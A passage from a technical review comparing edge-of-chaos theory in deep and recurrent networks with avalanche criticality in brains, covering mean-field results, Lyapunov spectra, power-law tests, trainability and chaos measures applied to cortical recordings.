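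This is because a shared matrix keeps returning activity to the same directions. Once the leading eigenvector dominates, the activity stays along it, or rotates within one plane if the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair. If the matrix stretches that direction more than average, it does so at every step. Fresh matrices send the activity in a new random direction each time, so strong and weak stretches tend to average out. In a network of 100 units, typical growth per layer with fresh weights is about 0.5% below σ, while the spectral radius of a shared matrix is usually a few percent above σ. A finite network with fresh weights therefore needs σ slightly above 1 to preserve a signal, in line with the shift that Caesar calculated for tanh networks. With shared weights, the network can amplify a signal even when σ is slightly below 1.

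### One theory for both architectures

In *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021) derived the mean-field equations of deep and recurrent networks with nonlinear units from a single starting point. The two derivations differ in one symbol, which marks whether two layers or time steps share weights. It is 1 for every pair of time steps in a recurrent network, but in a deep network it is 1 only when a layer is paired with itself and 0 otherwise.

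The theory makes all the same predictions within a single layer as within a single time step, including the variance of the activity and the correlation between the responses to two inputs. This holds even if the recurrent network receives a new input at every step. Because the correlation obeys the same equation in both architectures, they share the factor χ and the boundary at χ = 1. Helias and colleagues give the recurrent network's largest Lyapunov exponent as half the logarithm of χ. They also identify the depth scale of Schoenholz and colleagues with the time over which two states of a recurrent network converge.

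Other results support the same conclusion. Bayesian learning averages over all random networks, weighting each by how well it fits the training data. Segadlo and colleagues predict that infinitely wide networks of both kinds perform identically under Bayesian learning if the output depends only on the last layer or step. In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) found that a random network computes any given yes-or-no function with the same probability whether its layers share weights or have fresh ones. When they trained both kinds on small images of handwritten digits, sharing weights between hidden layers lowered accuracy only slightly.

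*The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) extends the equivalence to gradient descent by proving that infinitely wide recurrent networks with and without shared weights have the same tangent kernel, a function that determines how they learn. But the weights hardly move from their initial values in this limit, so we can infer little from the theorem about networks that learn new features of their data.

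A deep network with independently drawn weights in each layer has uncorrelated activity across layers, unless the layers' biases are correlated. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, which generally makes its activity correlated across time. Helias and Dahmen trace the name "dynamic mean-field theory" to these correlations.

Tanh units are an exception in discrete time. Segadlo and colleagues show that if a network of these units receives input only at the first step and has no constant biases, the correlations between steps vanish at infinite width. A unit's activity at one step then has no linear relationship with its activity at the next, even when the network is only weakly chaotic.

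The 1988 model behaves very differently from the layered theory because its units change gradually, and its activity slows down as g falls toward 1. In the layered theory, only the difference between two inputs slows down at the edge, not the activity that a single input produces. The growth rates just above the threshold also differ slightly. The exponent is about (g−1)²/2 per time constant in the 1988 model and about 2(σw−1)²/3 per layer in the layer equations for tanh units without biases.

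Shared weights also make the theory less accurate for finite networks. A recurrent network with 500 units and 15 steps has 250,000 recurrent weights, while 15 layers with separate weights have 3.75 million, so chance variations average out less in the recurrent network. Segadlo and colleagues consistently found larger fluctuations in recurrent networks, because random deviations at different time steps reinforce one another. In ReLU networks with a weight variance of 1.73, below the instability at 2, each unit fluctuated around its own nonzero level, contrary to the theory. The discrepancy shrank as the width increased from 1,000 to 10,000 units.

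*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) found a similar limit in gated recurrent networks, which learn how much of their previous state to keep. Its theory assumes fresh weights at every step. The predictions agreed well with simulations that met this assumption but deviated from training results for networks with shared weights.

### What layers lack

The exact correspondence covers what happens at a single step in an infinitely wide network. Several features of an ongoing process lie outside it.

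A Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time, but a deep network has a limited number of layers. If χ is 1.1, the distance between two inputs grows by a factor of only 1.6 over ten layers. A recurrent network with the same χ would enlarge a tiny difference by a factor of about 10²⁰ in a thousand steps, if the difference had room to grow. One can still calculate an average growth rate over ten layers, but it doesn't determine what would happen in the long run.

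A recurrent network's update rule determines its next step, but nothing in a 50-layer network determines what a 51st layer would do. Before training, the procedure that draws the weights can generate any number of further layers. The exponent therefore describes that procedure more than the individual network. After training, each layer has its own adjusted weights, and no common procedure remains for producing the next one.

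The two exponents also rest on different comparisons. In mean-field theory, the same calculation covers two inputs to a deep network and two starting states of a recurrent network. But once a recurrent network has settled, its states lie on an attractor that its own dynamics produce, and one can disturb it at any moment and follow the disturbance for as long as necessary. A deep network's starting points come from its data. Two photographs, for example, are usually far apart, and the network processes each in a separate pass. Its sensitivity to their difference is a property of its input-output function and doesn't require a process that could have gone differently.

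Without input, a chaotic recurrent network can keep itself active indefinitely. A tanh feedforward network with zero input stays silent unless it has biases. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) compares biases to external fields or spontaneous activity. The comparison is limited because a fixed network with zero input produces the same pattern on every pass.

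Each layer is also active only once per pass, so no unit can influence its own later state. In a recurrent network, a unit's influence can return to it, but in the 1988 model this effect is negligible because the weights in the two directions between any pair of units are independent. Mozeika and colleagues note that this asymmetry is crucial to their equivalence. If the two weights tended to be similar, the returning influence would be stronger, and a deep network with weights drawn separately for each layer could not reproduce it.

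A plain deep network has no equivalent of "the same unit later." Unit 7 of one layer and unit 7 of the next share only a number, since one can renumber the units of any hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can follow a single neuron and measure how long its activity stays correlated with its own past.

Language models do form a process in time, since they feed each word they produce back in as part of their next input, with the same weights on every pass. That process is separate from the flow of signals through the layers, so a critical initialization of the layers doesn't place the process across passes at an edge of chaos.

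### Residual networks as steps in time

The best reply to these objections is that a stack of residual layers resembles a simulation of a continuous process. A computer simulating dx/dt = F(x) repeatedly computes x + h·F(x), where h is a short time step. A residual layer computes x + F(x), which has the same form. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) describes residual networks as unrolled recurrent networks, whose weights may be shared across layers or separate.

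Residual connections supply part of the continuity that plain layers lack. Each layer passes its input x on unchanged and adds F(x) to it, so each unit corresponds to the same unit in the next layer, and its activity can stay correlated with its values in earlier layers. If every layer also uses the same F, the stack is a recurrent network run for a finite number of steps.

If each layer has its own independent random weights, the network no longer resembles a smooth differential equation. Suppose L layers together represent one unit of time, and each adds 1/L times a random change of size 1. If the changes all point in nearly the same direction, as they do when the layers share weights and the steps are short, they add up to about 1. If they are independent, they add up to only about 1/√L, like the steps of a random walk. This is 0.1 for 100 layers and 0.01 for 10,000, so the total change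 approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

Making each random change larger, about 1/√L, keeps the total finite. The limit is then a stochastic differential equation, which Helias and colleagues define as one where the random part of each step has a variance proportional to the step's length. The randomness comes from the weights, so the rule for how the state changes is random and new at every moment of "time". A smooth equation requires neighboring layers to have similar weights. Training might produce such weights, but the usual initialization doesn't.

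To reproduce the 1988 model in steps of a tenth of a time constant, each layer would have to compute 0.9·x + 0.1·J·tanh(x), with the same matrix J in every layer. This update includes a leak that standard residual layers lack. At g = 1.1, a tiny gap takes about 200 time constants to grow 2.7-fold, so showing that growth would take about 2,000 layers. The simulation would still end at the last layer, and imitating a driven network would require new input at each layer.

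## Avalanche criticality and edge-of-chaos criticality

Neuroscientists who describe the brain as critical often mean avalanche criticality, in which a burst of activity neither dies out quickly nor grows until it takes over the network. Many writers equate this with the edge of chaos. The review *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, for example, mentions "edge of chaos" as another name for the critical state in general. The two kinds of criticality coincide in some networks, but in others they occur at different connection strengths, or only one of them exists.

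### Branching processes and avalanches

A neuronal avalanche is a burst of activity bounded by silence. Researchers identify avalanches by dividing a recording into short time bins and finding unbroken runs of bins that each contain at least one spike. The number of bins in a run is the avalanche's duration, and the total number of spikes is its size.

The simplest model of an avalanche is a branching process. Each active unit activates a random number of others at the next step and then falls silent. The average number it activates is the branching ratio m. If one unit is active at the start, m units are active after one step on average, m² after two, and so on. When m is below 1, the expected total is

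1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m),

which is 10 activations at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, cites an average ratio of 0.9875 in recordings from 14 living animals, which would give 80.

At m = 1, the average total number of activations is infinite, even though every avalanche eventually ends. If the number of units that each one activates follows a Poisson distribution, an avalanche has a chance of about 2/t of lasting t steps, and those that do have about t/2 active units at that point. Averaged over all avalanches, including those that have ended, about one unit is therefore active at every step, so the sum over steps grows without limit. Above m = 1, some avalanches in an infinitely large network never end, about 18% of them at m = 1.1. A branching ratio of 1 separates a silent phase, in which all activity dies out, from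 a phase in which activity can sustain itself.

At the critical point, avalanche sizes and durations follow power laws, so avalanches have no typical size. The number of avalanches of size S falls as S^(−τ) and the number of duration T as T^(−α), with τ = 3/2 and α = 2 for a branching process. At a branching ratio of m = 0.9, the power law for sizes holds only up to roughly 200 activations.

The two exponents are related because longer avalanches are also larger. Suppose the average size of an avalanche of duration T grows as T^γ. The avalanches that last longer than T are then roughly those larger than T^γ, so the two groups must shrink at the same rate as T increases. The share lasting longer than T falls as T^(−(α−1)), and the share larger than T^γ falls as T^(−γ(τ−1)). Setting these equal gives

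γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

For a branching process, γ is 2, so an avalanche that lasts ten times as long is typically a hundred times as large. Researchers also test for shape collapse, in which the average rise and fall of activity has the same shape for short and long avalanches after rescaling.

### Activity and differences

The branching ratio describes how activity spreads within one network, while the Lyapunov exponent describes how a difference between two copies of a network grows.

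| | Avalanche criticality | Edge of chaos |
|---|---|---|
| What one follows | number of active units | distance between two copies |
| Phase on one side | activity dies out | differences die out |
| Phase on the other side | activity sustains itself | differences grow |
| Condition at the boundary | branching ratio of 1 | largest Lyapunov exponent of 0 |

Avalanche criticality and edge-of-chaos criticality are easy to confuse because differences between two copies of a network can spread as a branching process, just as activity can. In the threshold networks of Bertschinger and Natschläger, the quantity K·P, which is 1 at the edge of chaos, is the branching ratio for differences. If one copy is silent, the other differs from it only where it is active, so the spread of differences is the same as the spread of activity. Once both copies are active, units can pass on activity without passing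 on differences.

A network can pass from silence to lasting activity without ever becoming chaotic. Suppose each of N tanh units receives an excitatory connection of strength w/N from every unit. All units then have the same activity x, which changes at each step to tanh(w·x). Activity dies out when w is below 1 and can sustain itself when w is above 1. At w = 1.5, it settles at x ≈ 0.86, where each step shrinks a small difference by about 60%. The network's Lyapunov exponent is zero at w = 1 and negative on both sides, as in the logistic map at r = 3.

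Conversely, a network under constant noise can have an edge of chaos but no avalanches in the sense defined here. Schuecker and colleagues found the onset of chaos at g = 1.48 in such a network, but the noise keeps every unit active on both sides of that boundary, so there is no silent phase.

In the 1988 model without input, lasting activity and chaos both begin at g = 1. This follows from the model's random mix of positive and negative weights, and the definitions alone don't guarantee it.

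### Heavy-tailed connections

In *Edge of chaos and avalanches in neural networks*, Kuśmierz, Ogawa and Toyoizumi (2019) studied a network in which the two critical points coincide and avalanches appear. Its units output 1 when their total input exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The weights follow a Cauchy distribution of width g/N, whose heavy tails make very large values much more common than in a normal distribution.

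Almost all the weights in a large network of this kind are tiny, but a few are larger than θ, which is strong enough for one active unit to activate another on its own. Each unit has g/(πθ) of these strong connections on average. When very few units are active, weaker inputs rarely add up to enough to activate a unit, so activity spreads almost entirely through the strong connections, as a branching process with a ratio of g/(πθ). The critical point is where this ratio equals 1, at g = πθ.

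Chaos begins at the same value. Below it the network is silent, so changing one unit in one copy starts an avalanche that dies out. Above it, the changed unit still activates others through its strong connections and also affects units that are already active. Differences between the copies therefore grow at least as fast as the branching ratio implies. In simulations at the critical point, avalanche sizes and durations followed the power laws of a branching process.

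The shape of the weight distribution strongly affects how activity changes at the onset of chaos. With normally distributed weights and 13 or more connections per unit, activity jumps instead of rising smoothly from zero. The network cannot sustain activity in fewer than about 11% of its units, and near the transition it switches between silence and this level, so it cannot stay at the edge of chaos. With 12 or fewer connections the transition is smooth, but many real neurons receive about 10,000. The Cauchy network can sustain arbitrarily low activity, and its equations give about 5% of units active at 1% above its critical gain. Kuśmierz and colleagues found the same contrast in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple spiking model, where the lowest sustained rate with normally distributed weights was about 40 spikes per second.

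Synaptic strengths measured in the mammalian cortex and in fruit flies have heavy tails, according to *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025). But whether avalanche criticality and the edge of chaos coincide also depends on the threshold. With tanh units, an infinite network with Cauchy-distributed weights is chaotic at every positive gain, so it has no transition to chaos.

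Xie and colleagues showed that finite tanh networks with heavy-tailed weights have a sharp transition from silence to chaos. The critical gain varies from one random network to another and depends on the network's size N, falling roughly as 1/ln N for Cauchy weights. Above this gain, the largest Lyapunov exponent stays near zero over a wider range of gains than with normally distributed weights. A brain with heavy-tailed synapses might therefore stay near the edge of chaos without precise tuning. However, the chaotic activity also occupies fewer dimensions.

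### A spiking network that is chaotic throughout

Kuśmierz and colleagues' threshold units have no dynamics of their own. Kanders and Stoop (*Is cortical criticality unique?*, 2018) used more realistic model neurons that can reproduce most firing patterns of real neurons. Their network had 128 neurons, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory, each connected to five others. One neuron fired spontaneously, and all received occasional random input. They varied one factor that scaled every connection.

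At a factor of 0.13 avalanches were small, and at 0.15 there were too many large ones. At 0.139 their sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents 2.41 and 2.93. Average size grew as duration to the power 1.37, as the relation between the other two exponents predicts. The shapes of longer avalanches also collapsed onto one curve, though with some noise.

The network was chaotic at this critical point. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, which would be near zero at the edge of chaos, was 17.8 per second at connection strengths of both 0.13 and 0.139, and 16.4 at 0.15. At the avalanche critical point, a tiny difference between two copies of the network would grow 2.7-fold in about 56 milliseconds. The sum of the positive exponents rose from 28 to 46 to 88 per second, so chaos became more intense as the connections strengthened, even though the largest exponent fell slightly.

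The chaos came mostly from the spontaneously firing neuron, whose own Lyapunov exponent was 20 per second in isolation. The same group's follow-up, *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, argues that this neuron did not make the result inevitable, because connections to non-chaotic neurons can make a chaotic one regular. The group varied the connection strength over its whole biologically meaningful range in many randomly generated networks and found one avalanche critical point, where the largest exponent was still clearly positive. The exponent crossed zero only at much stronger coupling, where the neurons had become highly synchronized and avalanche tests gave no convincing sign of a critical point.

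The group also reported indications of the same separation in integrate-and-fire networks whose spontaneously active neuron fired regularly. This is better evidence against the objection than the original result, although the group examined these networks in less detail. The networks are small, and in the original one avalanche sizes follow a power law only from 6 to 100 spikes. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that avalanche criticality doesn't imply the edge of chaos.

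### Two routes to instability in cortex

Eigenvalues also explain the difference between the two kinds of criticality. In a large random network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the eigenvalues of the connection matrix form a disk, as in the 1988 model, plus one separate eigenvalue. The disk's radius depends on how much the connections vary. The separate eigenvalue depends on their average, and therefore on the balance between excitation and inhibition. The network becomes unstable if either the edge of the disk or the separate eigenvalue reaches 1.

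*Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* (Dahmen, Grün and colleagues, 2019) associates avalanche criticality with the separate eigenvalue. When this eigenvalue is close to 1, the activity of all neurons tends to rise and fall together, which produces large, slow swings in total activity. When the edge of the disk is close to 1 instead, many patterns of activity decay slowly, but in each, some neurons become more active while others become less active. Strong inhibition can keep the total nearly constant, so no avalanches appear. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as long as the activity of a single neuron, and the same formula gives the size of an avalanche.

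Dahmen and colleagues analyzed recordings of 155 neurons in the motor cortex of an awake macaque, over 400 milliseconds in each of 141 trials, to find out which kind of criticality a real cortex shows. Total activity fluctuated weakly and quickly, which is evidence against avalanche criticality. The average correlation between neurons was close to zero, but the correlations varied widely from pair to pair. The team derived a formula that links this spread to the largest eigenvalue of the connectivity matrix. For an estimated 10,000 or more neurons under the electrodes, the formula gives an eigenvalue just below 1.

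Simulations with more realistic wiring and spiking neurons supported the formula. But the formula gives the point where small disturbances start to grow in a linear approximation, and Schuecker and colleagues showed that a driven network reaches this point before it becomes chaotic. The recordings therefore suggest that this cortex was close to instability, but they don't show how close it was to chaos. Since the average and the spread of the connections can change separately, Dahmen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of criticality could exist in different brain regions or even in the same local network.

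### Why power laws are not enough

Evidence for avalanche criticality usually consists of power laws, the relation between their exponents, and shape collapse, but a system can have all three without being a network at a critical point.

Beggs gives an example based on a fair coin. A counter starts at zero, rises by 1 for each head and falls by 1 for each tail, and its sign is ignored. Each trip away from zero and back counts as an avalanche, and its size is the sum of the counter's values along the way. Three heads followed by three tails make an avalanche of duration 6 and size 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. After two billion simulated flips, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents 1.32 and 1.49. Average size grew with duration with exponent 1.50, close to the 1.53 predicted from the other two exponents, and the avalanche shapes also collapsed onto a single curve. The coin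 even has phases, since biasing it toward heads or tails destroys the power laws.

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, made the same point with model neurons. They were responding to an experimental study that reported matching exponents in awake animals, anesthetized animals, brain slices and cultured neurons. One of their two control systems was a standard network of spiking neurons away from any critical point. The other had no connections, and its neurons fired at random at a shared rate that drifted up and down. All 32,000 avalanche distributions from these simulations passed the study's test for power laws. For many choices of cutoff, the exponents also satisfied the relation. Destexhe and Touboul don't expect the relation to hold for the largest avalanches in an infinitely large system, but real recordings are short and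 cover few neurons.

Beggs replied that random processes of this kind lack three features of living neural networks. The first is dependence on connections. Drugs that block excitatory or inhibitory synapses disrupt the power laws in brain tissue, but unconnected neurons have no synapses to block. The second is information transmission. In the same spiking model, without strong background noise, the response carried the most information about a stimulus when the network was near the transition between active and inactive phases. This peak vanished when Beggs reduced the share of possible connections from 10% to 1%. The third is long-term memory. Each coin flip is independent of earlier ones, whereas human brain recordings show correlations that fade slowly over time.

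The drug experiments are the strongest part of this reply for tissue in a dish, which receives no signals from the rest of a brain. In a living animal, such signals are harder to rule out, and a drug might change how neurons respond to them. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) adds to the difficulty with a simulation of 1,024 unconnected neurons that respond to five slowly changing hidden signals. Average avalanche size grew as duration to the power 1.24, exactly the value predicted from the other two exponents and within the range commonly reported for real neurons. The signatures of criticality appeared over a wide range of settings, without fine-tuning.

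None of these tests compares two copies of a system. Even if a brain recording passed all of them and the avalanches clearly came from interacting neurons, that would not show that the brain was at the edge of chaos. Kanders and Stoop's network passed the main avalanche tests even though it was strongly chaotic.

### Avalanches across layers

The same methods can be applied to deep feedforward networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues defined avalanches in randomly initialized tanh networks by following the strength of a signal, √q, from layer to layer. An avalanche's duration is the number of layers over which the signal stays at least as strong as the input, and its size is the sum of the signal's excess strength over those layers.

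The networks had 3,000 layers with 25 to 1,000 units each, no biases, and a weight variance σw² slightly above 1. The excess over 1 compensated for the networks' finite width and was smaller for wider networks. Networks of each width received random inputs of fixed strength until they had produced about four million avalanches, with new weights drawn after every 5,000 inputs.

Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. In the widest networks, average size grew as duration to the power 1.53. The value predicted from the size and duration exponents was 1.59, and shape collapse gave 1.58. Ghavasieh and colleagues point out that these values match Barkhausen noise, the crackling of iron as it becomes magnetized. They don't match the branching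 process, which has exponents of 1.5 for size, 2 for duration and 2 for the growth of average size with duration.

These exponents are also very close to the 1.32, 1.49 and 1.50 that Beggs got from coin flips, probably because both processes are random walks. When signals are weak, each layer of fresh random weights multiplies the signal's strength by a random factor close to 1, so the logarithm of the strength follows a random walk, like the distance between two inputs in Caesar's analysis. An avalanche ends when the signal falls below its starting strength, so it corresponds to one trip of the random walk away from its starting point and back. The power laws show that the average growth per layer is close to zero, but they are weak evidence that the units cooperate as atoms do in a magnet.

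Mean-field theory gives better evidence for a phase transition. Without biases, the signal in a very deep and wide network dies out if σw² is 1 or less. Just above 1, it settles at a strength of √((1 − 1/σw²)/2), which is 0.10 at σw² = 1.02 and 0.19 at 1.08. The transition from no activity to lasting activity is therefore continuous. Ghavasieh and colleagues define the susceptibility as the rate at which the final strength changes with σw². It is about 3.5 at σw² = 1.01 and 35 at 1.0001, and becomes infinite at 1.

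They also tested untrained residual networks for image recognition, with up to 152 layers. The power laws were less clean, and average avalanche size grew as the square of duration, as in a branching process. Varying the scale factor in the normalization layers produced a transition near 1. Earlier experiments by others had found that these networks perform worse when this factor is above 1 or very small.

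### The line of greatest susceptibility

Biases remove the transition between silence and activity because they keep units active even when the signal from earlier layers has died out. With nonzero bias variance σb², the susceptibility has a finite peak near σw² = 1 instead of diverging. This peak gets lower as σb² increases and eventually disappears. Ghavasieh and colleagues call the regime with a finite peak quasi-critical, and the peaks form a line in the plot of weight variance against bias variance.

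By contrast, biases only shift the edge of chaos, because two inputs to one network share the same biases and can still become more or less alike. The two critical lines meet only at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0. Elsewhere on the edge of chaos, the network preserves the relation between two inputs to great depth, but not the strength of each signal.

To see which line matters for learning, Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks with 300 layers of 300 units on images of handwritten digits. After ten passes through the training images, only the networks that started in the region of high susceptibility had learned to classify them. With larger bias variance, this trainable region narrowed and moved toward larger weight variances, and at σb² ≈ 0.006 no network learned. The position of the susceptibility peak correlated at 0.98 with the weight variance at which learning became possible, and at 0.99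 in a second experiment with photographs. The height of the peak predicted the width of the trainable region less well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.58.

Large inputs have a similar effect to biases. Raising the input strength from 0.1 to 1.7 lowered the peak and moved it to a larger weight variance. Since engineers usually rescale data to a strength of about 1, even a network without biases doesn't operate exactly at the critical point.

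Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that susceptibility predicts trainability more reliably than the edge of chaos does. Their experiments support this for very deep tanh networks that have to learn quickly. However, they measured accuracy only on the training images, used one training algorithm with one learning rate, and gave no matching correlations for distance from the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues' rule for trainable depth, which sets no depth limit at the edge, held at a bias variance of 0.05. That is about eight times the value at which Ghavasieh and colleagues' networks failed to learn, and some of those networks might have learned with a different learning rate or more time.

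## Measuring distance from the edge in artificial networks and in brain recordings

In an artificial network, researchers can measure directly whether small differences in state grow or shrink, because they know the equations and can restart the network from any state with the same input. They can't do this with a brain, so they have to infer its sensitivity from recordings.

### Exponents from known equations

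The simplest method is to run two copies of a network from almost the same state. After a short time, the researcher measures how much the gap between them has grown, scales it back to its original size and repeats the process. The average logarithm of the growth factor per unit of time is the largest Lyapunov exponent.

The full spectrum requires the Jacobian. If the 1988 model runs in time steps of length Δt, measured in time constants, a small difference δ between two states becomes

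δ_i(t+Δt) = (1−Δt)·δ_i(t) + Δt·Σ_j J_ij·(1 − tanh²(x_j))·δ_j(t),

where 1 − tanh²(x_j) is the slope of the tanh curve at unit j's activation. To find N exponents, one has to follow N differences at once. It helps to picture them as arrows attached to the network's current state. The procedure that Engelken and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Run the network until it reaches its attractor, and discard this stretch.
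2. Choose N arrows of length 1, all perpendicular to one another.
3. At each time step, multiply every arrow by the Jacobian at the current state.
4. Every so often, make the arrows perpendicular again. Leave the direction of the first unchanged, remove from the second the part that lies along the first, and so on. Record each arrow's length, then reset it to 1.
5. Add up the logarithms of each arrow's recorded lengths and divide by the total time.

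A system with two variables shows why the fourth step matters. Its Jacobian turns the arrow (a, b) into (2a + b, b/2) at every step, so the exponents are ln 2 and −ln 2, or about 0.69 and −0.69. Without correction, after ten steps the arrow that started as (1, 0) is (1024, 0), and the one that started as (0, 1) is about (683, 0.001). They point in almost the same direction, so the information about shrinking is nearly lost in rounding errors. With correction, every step stretches the first arrow to length 2 and turns the second into (1, 0.5), which has length 0.5 after the part along the first is removed.

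The spectrum also gives the entropy rate and the attractor's dimension. The exact formula for the dimension is

D = k + (λ₁ + … + λ_k)/|λ_(k+1)|,

where k is the largest number of exponents, counted from the top, whose sum isn't negative. For the Lorenz system, k is 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.9/14.6, or 2.06. Its only positive exponent, 0.9 per unit of time, is also its entropy rate, which is about 1.3 bits.

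These numbers describe the simulated system, so they depend on its time step. At g = 10, Engelken and colleagues found that longer steps increased the number of positive exponents, the entropy rate and the attractor's dimension. By these measures, a network that updates in discrete steps can be much more chaotic than a continuous network with the same weights.

A largest exponent of zero also doesn't always mean that a network is at the edge of chaos. A continuous-time system without input always has a zero exponent unless it has settled at a fixed point, because a nudge along its own path only shifts it slightly forward or backward in time. When Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network to produce a sine wave, its largest exponent fell to zero. The trained network had a stable rhythm and nudges in every other direction died out, so it was not at the edge of chaos.

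### Driven and layered networks

The same procedure works for a driven network. Input that adds to the activations doesn't appear in the Jacobian, but it changes the states at which one evaluates the slopes. The exponents depend on the input's statistics, such as its strength, not on the particular sequence. The zero exponent for shifts in timing disappears, because the input determines where the network should be along its path. When Engelken and colleagues strengthened a random input, all the exponents moved toward −1 per time constant, the rate at which the leak alone shrinks a difference between states, and the entropy rate fell to zero.

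A negative largest Lyapunov exponent guarantees only that small differences in activity shrink. Engelken and colleagues point out that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity, so a large push can still move a network from one to another.

For a layered network, one multiplies the Jacobians of all L layers and takes the singular values s_i of the product. Each (ln s_i)/L is the average growth rate per layer in one direction. Unlike a Lyapunov exponent, this rate depends on the network's depth. For example, in a wide 200-layer ReLU network on its critical line, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows 33-fold, an average rate of 0.017 per layer. At 2,000 layers, the formula of Pennington and colleagues gives about 104-fold growth, or 0.002 per layer. The rate approaches zero with depth, even though the total stretching keeps growing.

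### A model of the cortex with known exponents

Brain recordings provide neither the network's equations nor its full state. Engelken and colleagues note that the amount of data needed to reconstruct an attractor from data alone grows exponentially with the attractor's dimension. Toker and colleagues add that researchers can establish a system's stability with certainty only in simulation, where they can control the noise and the starting state. They therefore checked a test for chaos on a model of the cortex before applying it to recordings.

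Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh had developed the model. It is called a mean-field model, but the term has a different meaning in the theory of random networks. The model describes the average activity of excitatory and inhibitory cells in patches of cortex, and it reproduces the slow electrical waves, below about 4 Hz, that large electrodes pick up. It also includes gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between inhibitory cells.

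Three settings represented waking, anesthesia and generalized seizures, which involve the whole cortex. The waking setting had balanced excitation and inhibition with strong gap junctions. The anesthesia setting had stronger inhibition and slightly weaker gap junctions, in line with the known effects of drugs such as propofol. The seizure setting had much weaker gap junctions. Toker and colleagues also simulated 773 other settings for ten seconds each. With the model's noise switched off, they calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent of every setting by measuring how fast two similar simulations diverged.

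Waking activity was weakly chaotic, anesthesia was strongly chaotic, and seizures were periodic, with a negative exponent. The model thus predicts that consciousness can be lost on either side of the edge. But its waking state is close to four critical points, and the onset of chaos is only one of them. The model represents anesthesia as crossing a different one, from a phase of high firing rates to a phase of low ones. So even in the model, more chaos could accompany the loss of consciousness without causing it.

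### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Toker and colleagues compared chaos with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how poorly a signal compresses. They first turned each signal into a string of 0s and 1s based on whether its momentary amplitude was above or below average. An algorithm then reads the string from left to right and counts the new pieces needed to build it, copying any sequence it has already read. In one standard version, an alternating string 010101… has three pieces at any length, while a random string of 1,000 digits has roughly 100.

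A purely random signal therefore scores highest, so the score reflects variety rather than meaning. Slow signals compress more easily, so Toker and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by that of a scrambled signal with the same mix of frequencies. They calculated a univariate version (the median over separate channels), a joint version (across all channels together) and a concatenated version (all channels merged into one string).

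Lempel-Ziv complexity was already in use as an index of consciousness. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, showed that it falls when people lose consciousness under propofol. Some other entropy measures are more reliable, however. Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, studied children with a genetic disorder that produces sleep-like slow waves while they are awake, children with the opposite disorder, and typical children. Measures of complexity generally distinguished waking from sleep better than the strength of particular frequencies did, but only entropy measures other than Lempel-Ziv complexity scored at least 90% in all three groups.

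In the cortical model, complexity was highest when the largest exponent was near zero and fell on both sides. Some settings on the periodic side scored as high as those on the chaotic side, so you can't tell from a high score which side a system is on.

### The 0-1 chaos test

Gottwald and Melbourne's 0-1 chaos test estimates from a single recorded signal whether the system that produced it is chaotic. The test moves a point around a plane, where each step's length is the signal's current value and the direction turns by a fixed angle between steps. If the signal is periodic, the movements largely cancel out and the point stays within a limited area. If the signal is chaotic, the point wanders as in a random walk, and the square of its distance from the start grows on average in proportion to time. The test repeats this for many angles and reports a statistic, K, that is close to 0 for bounded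 movement and close to 1 for steady wandering.

K approaches 0 or 1 as a recording gets longer, however close the system is to the edge. Real recordings are short, so K can take intermediate values, which tend to be higher for more strongly chaotic systems. K is therefore a graded index of chaos, but unlike an exponent, it isn't a rate, and no particular value of K corresponds in general to an exponent of zero.

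Random noise also makes the point wander, so the test assumes a mostly deterministic signal. Toker and colleagues compared their signals with artificial random ones and concluded that most of their signals met this condition. They also found no difference in randomness between brain states, which suggests that noise did not cause the differences in K.

The test needs a sequence of separate values, so they reduced each signal to its successive peaks and troughs. They first filtered out everything except the slowest rhythm between 1 and 6 Hz, which an algorithm identified separately for each channel, and dropped channels that had none. The average cutoff was 3.27 Hz, and at that frequency ten seconds of signal contain only about 65 peaks and troughs.

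In the cortical model, K correlated with the known largest exponent at r = 0.84, or 0.83 when Toker and colleagues calculated the exponents with the same noise added to both copies of the model. K therefore accounted for about 70% of the variation in the exponents. It probably works less well on brain recordings than these results suggest, because they chose the peaks-and-troughs method partly for its good match with the exponents in the same simulations.

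### Anesthesia, seizures and LSD

The recordings came from electrodes on the surface of the cortex or from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Toker and colleagues compared each subject's altered state with their own normal waking state or, for LSD, with a placebo session.

| State | Subjects | Recording | K | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
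| Anesthesia (propofol, in some cases with sevoflurane) | 2 macaques, 3 people with epilepsy | cortical electrodes | higher | lower |
| Generalized seizure | 3 people with epilepsy | cortical electrodes (2), MEG (1) | lower | lower |
| LSD | 16 people | MEG | slightly lower | higher |

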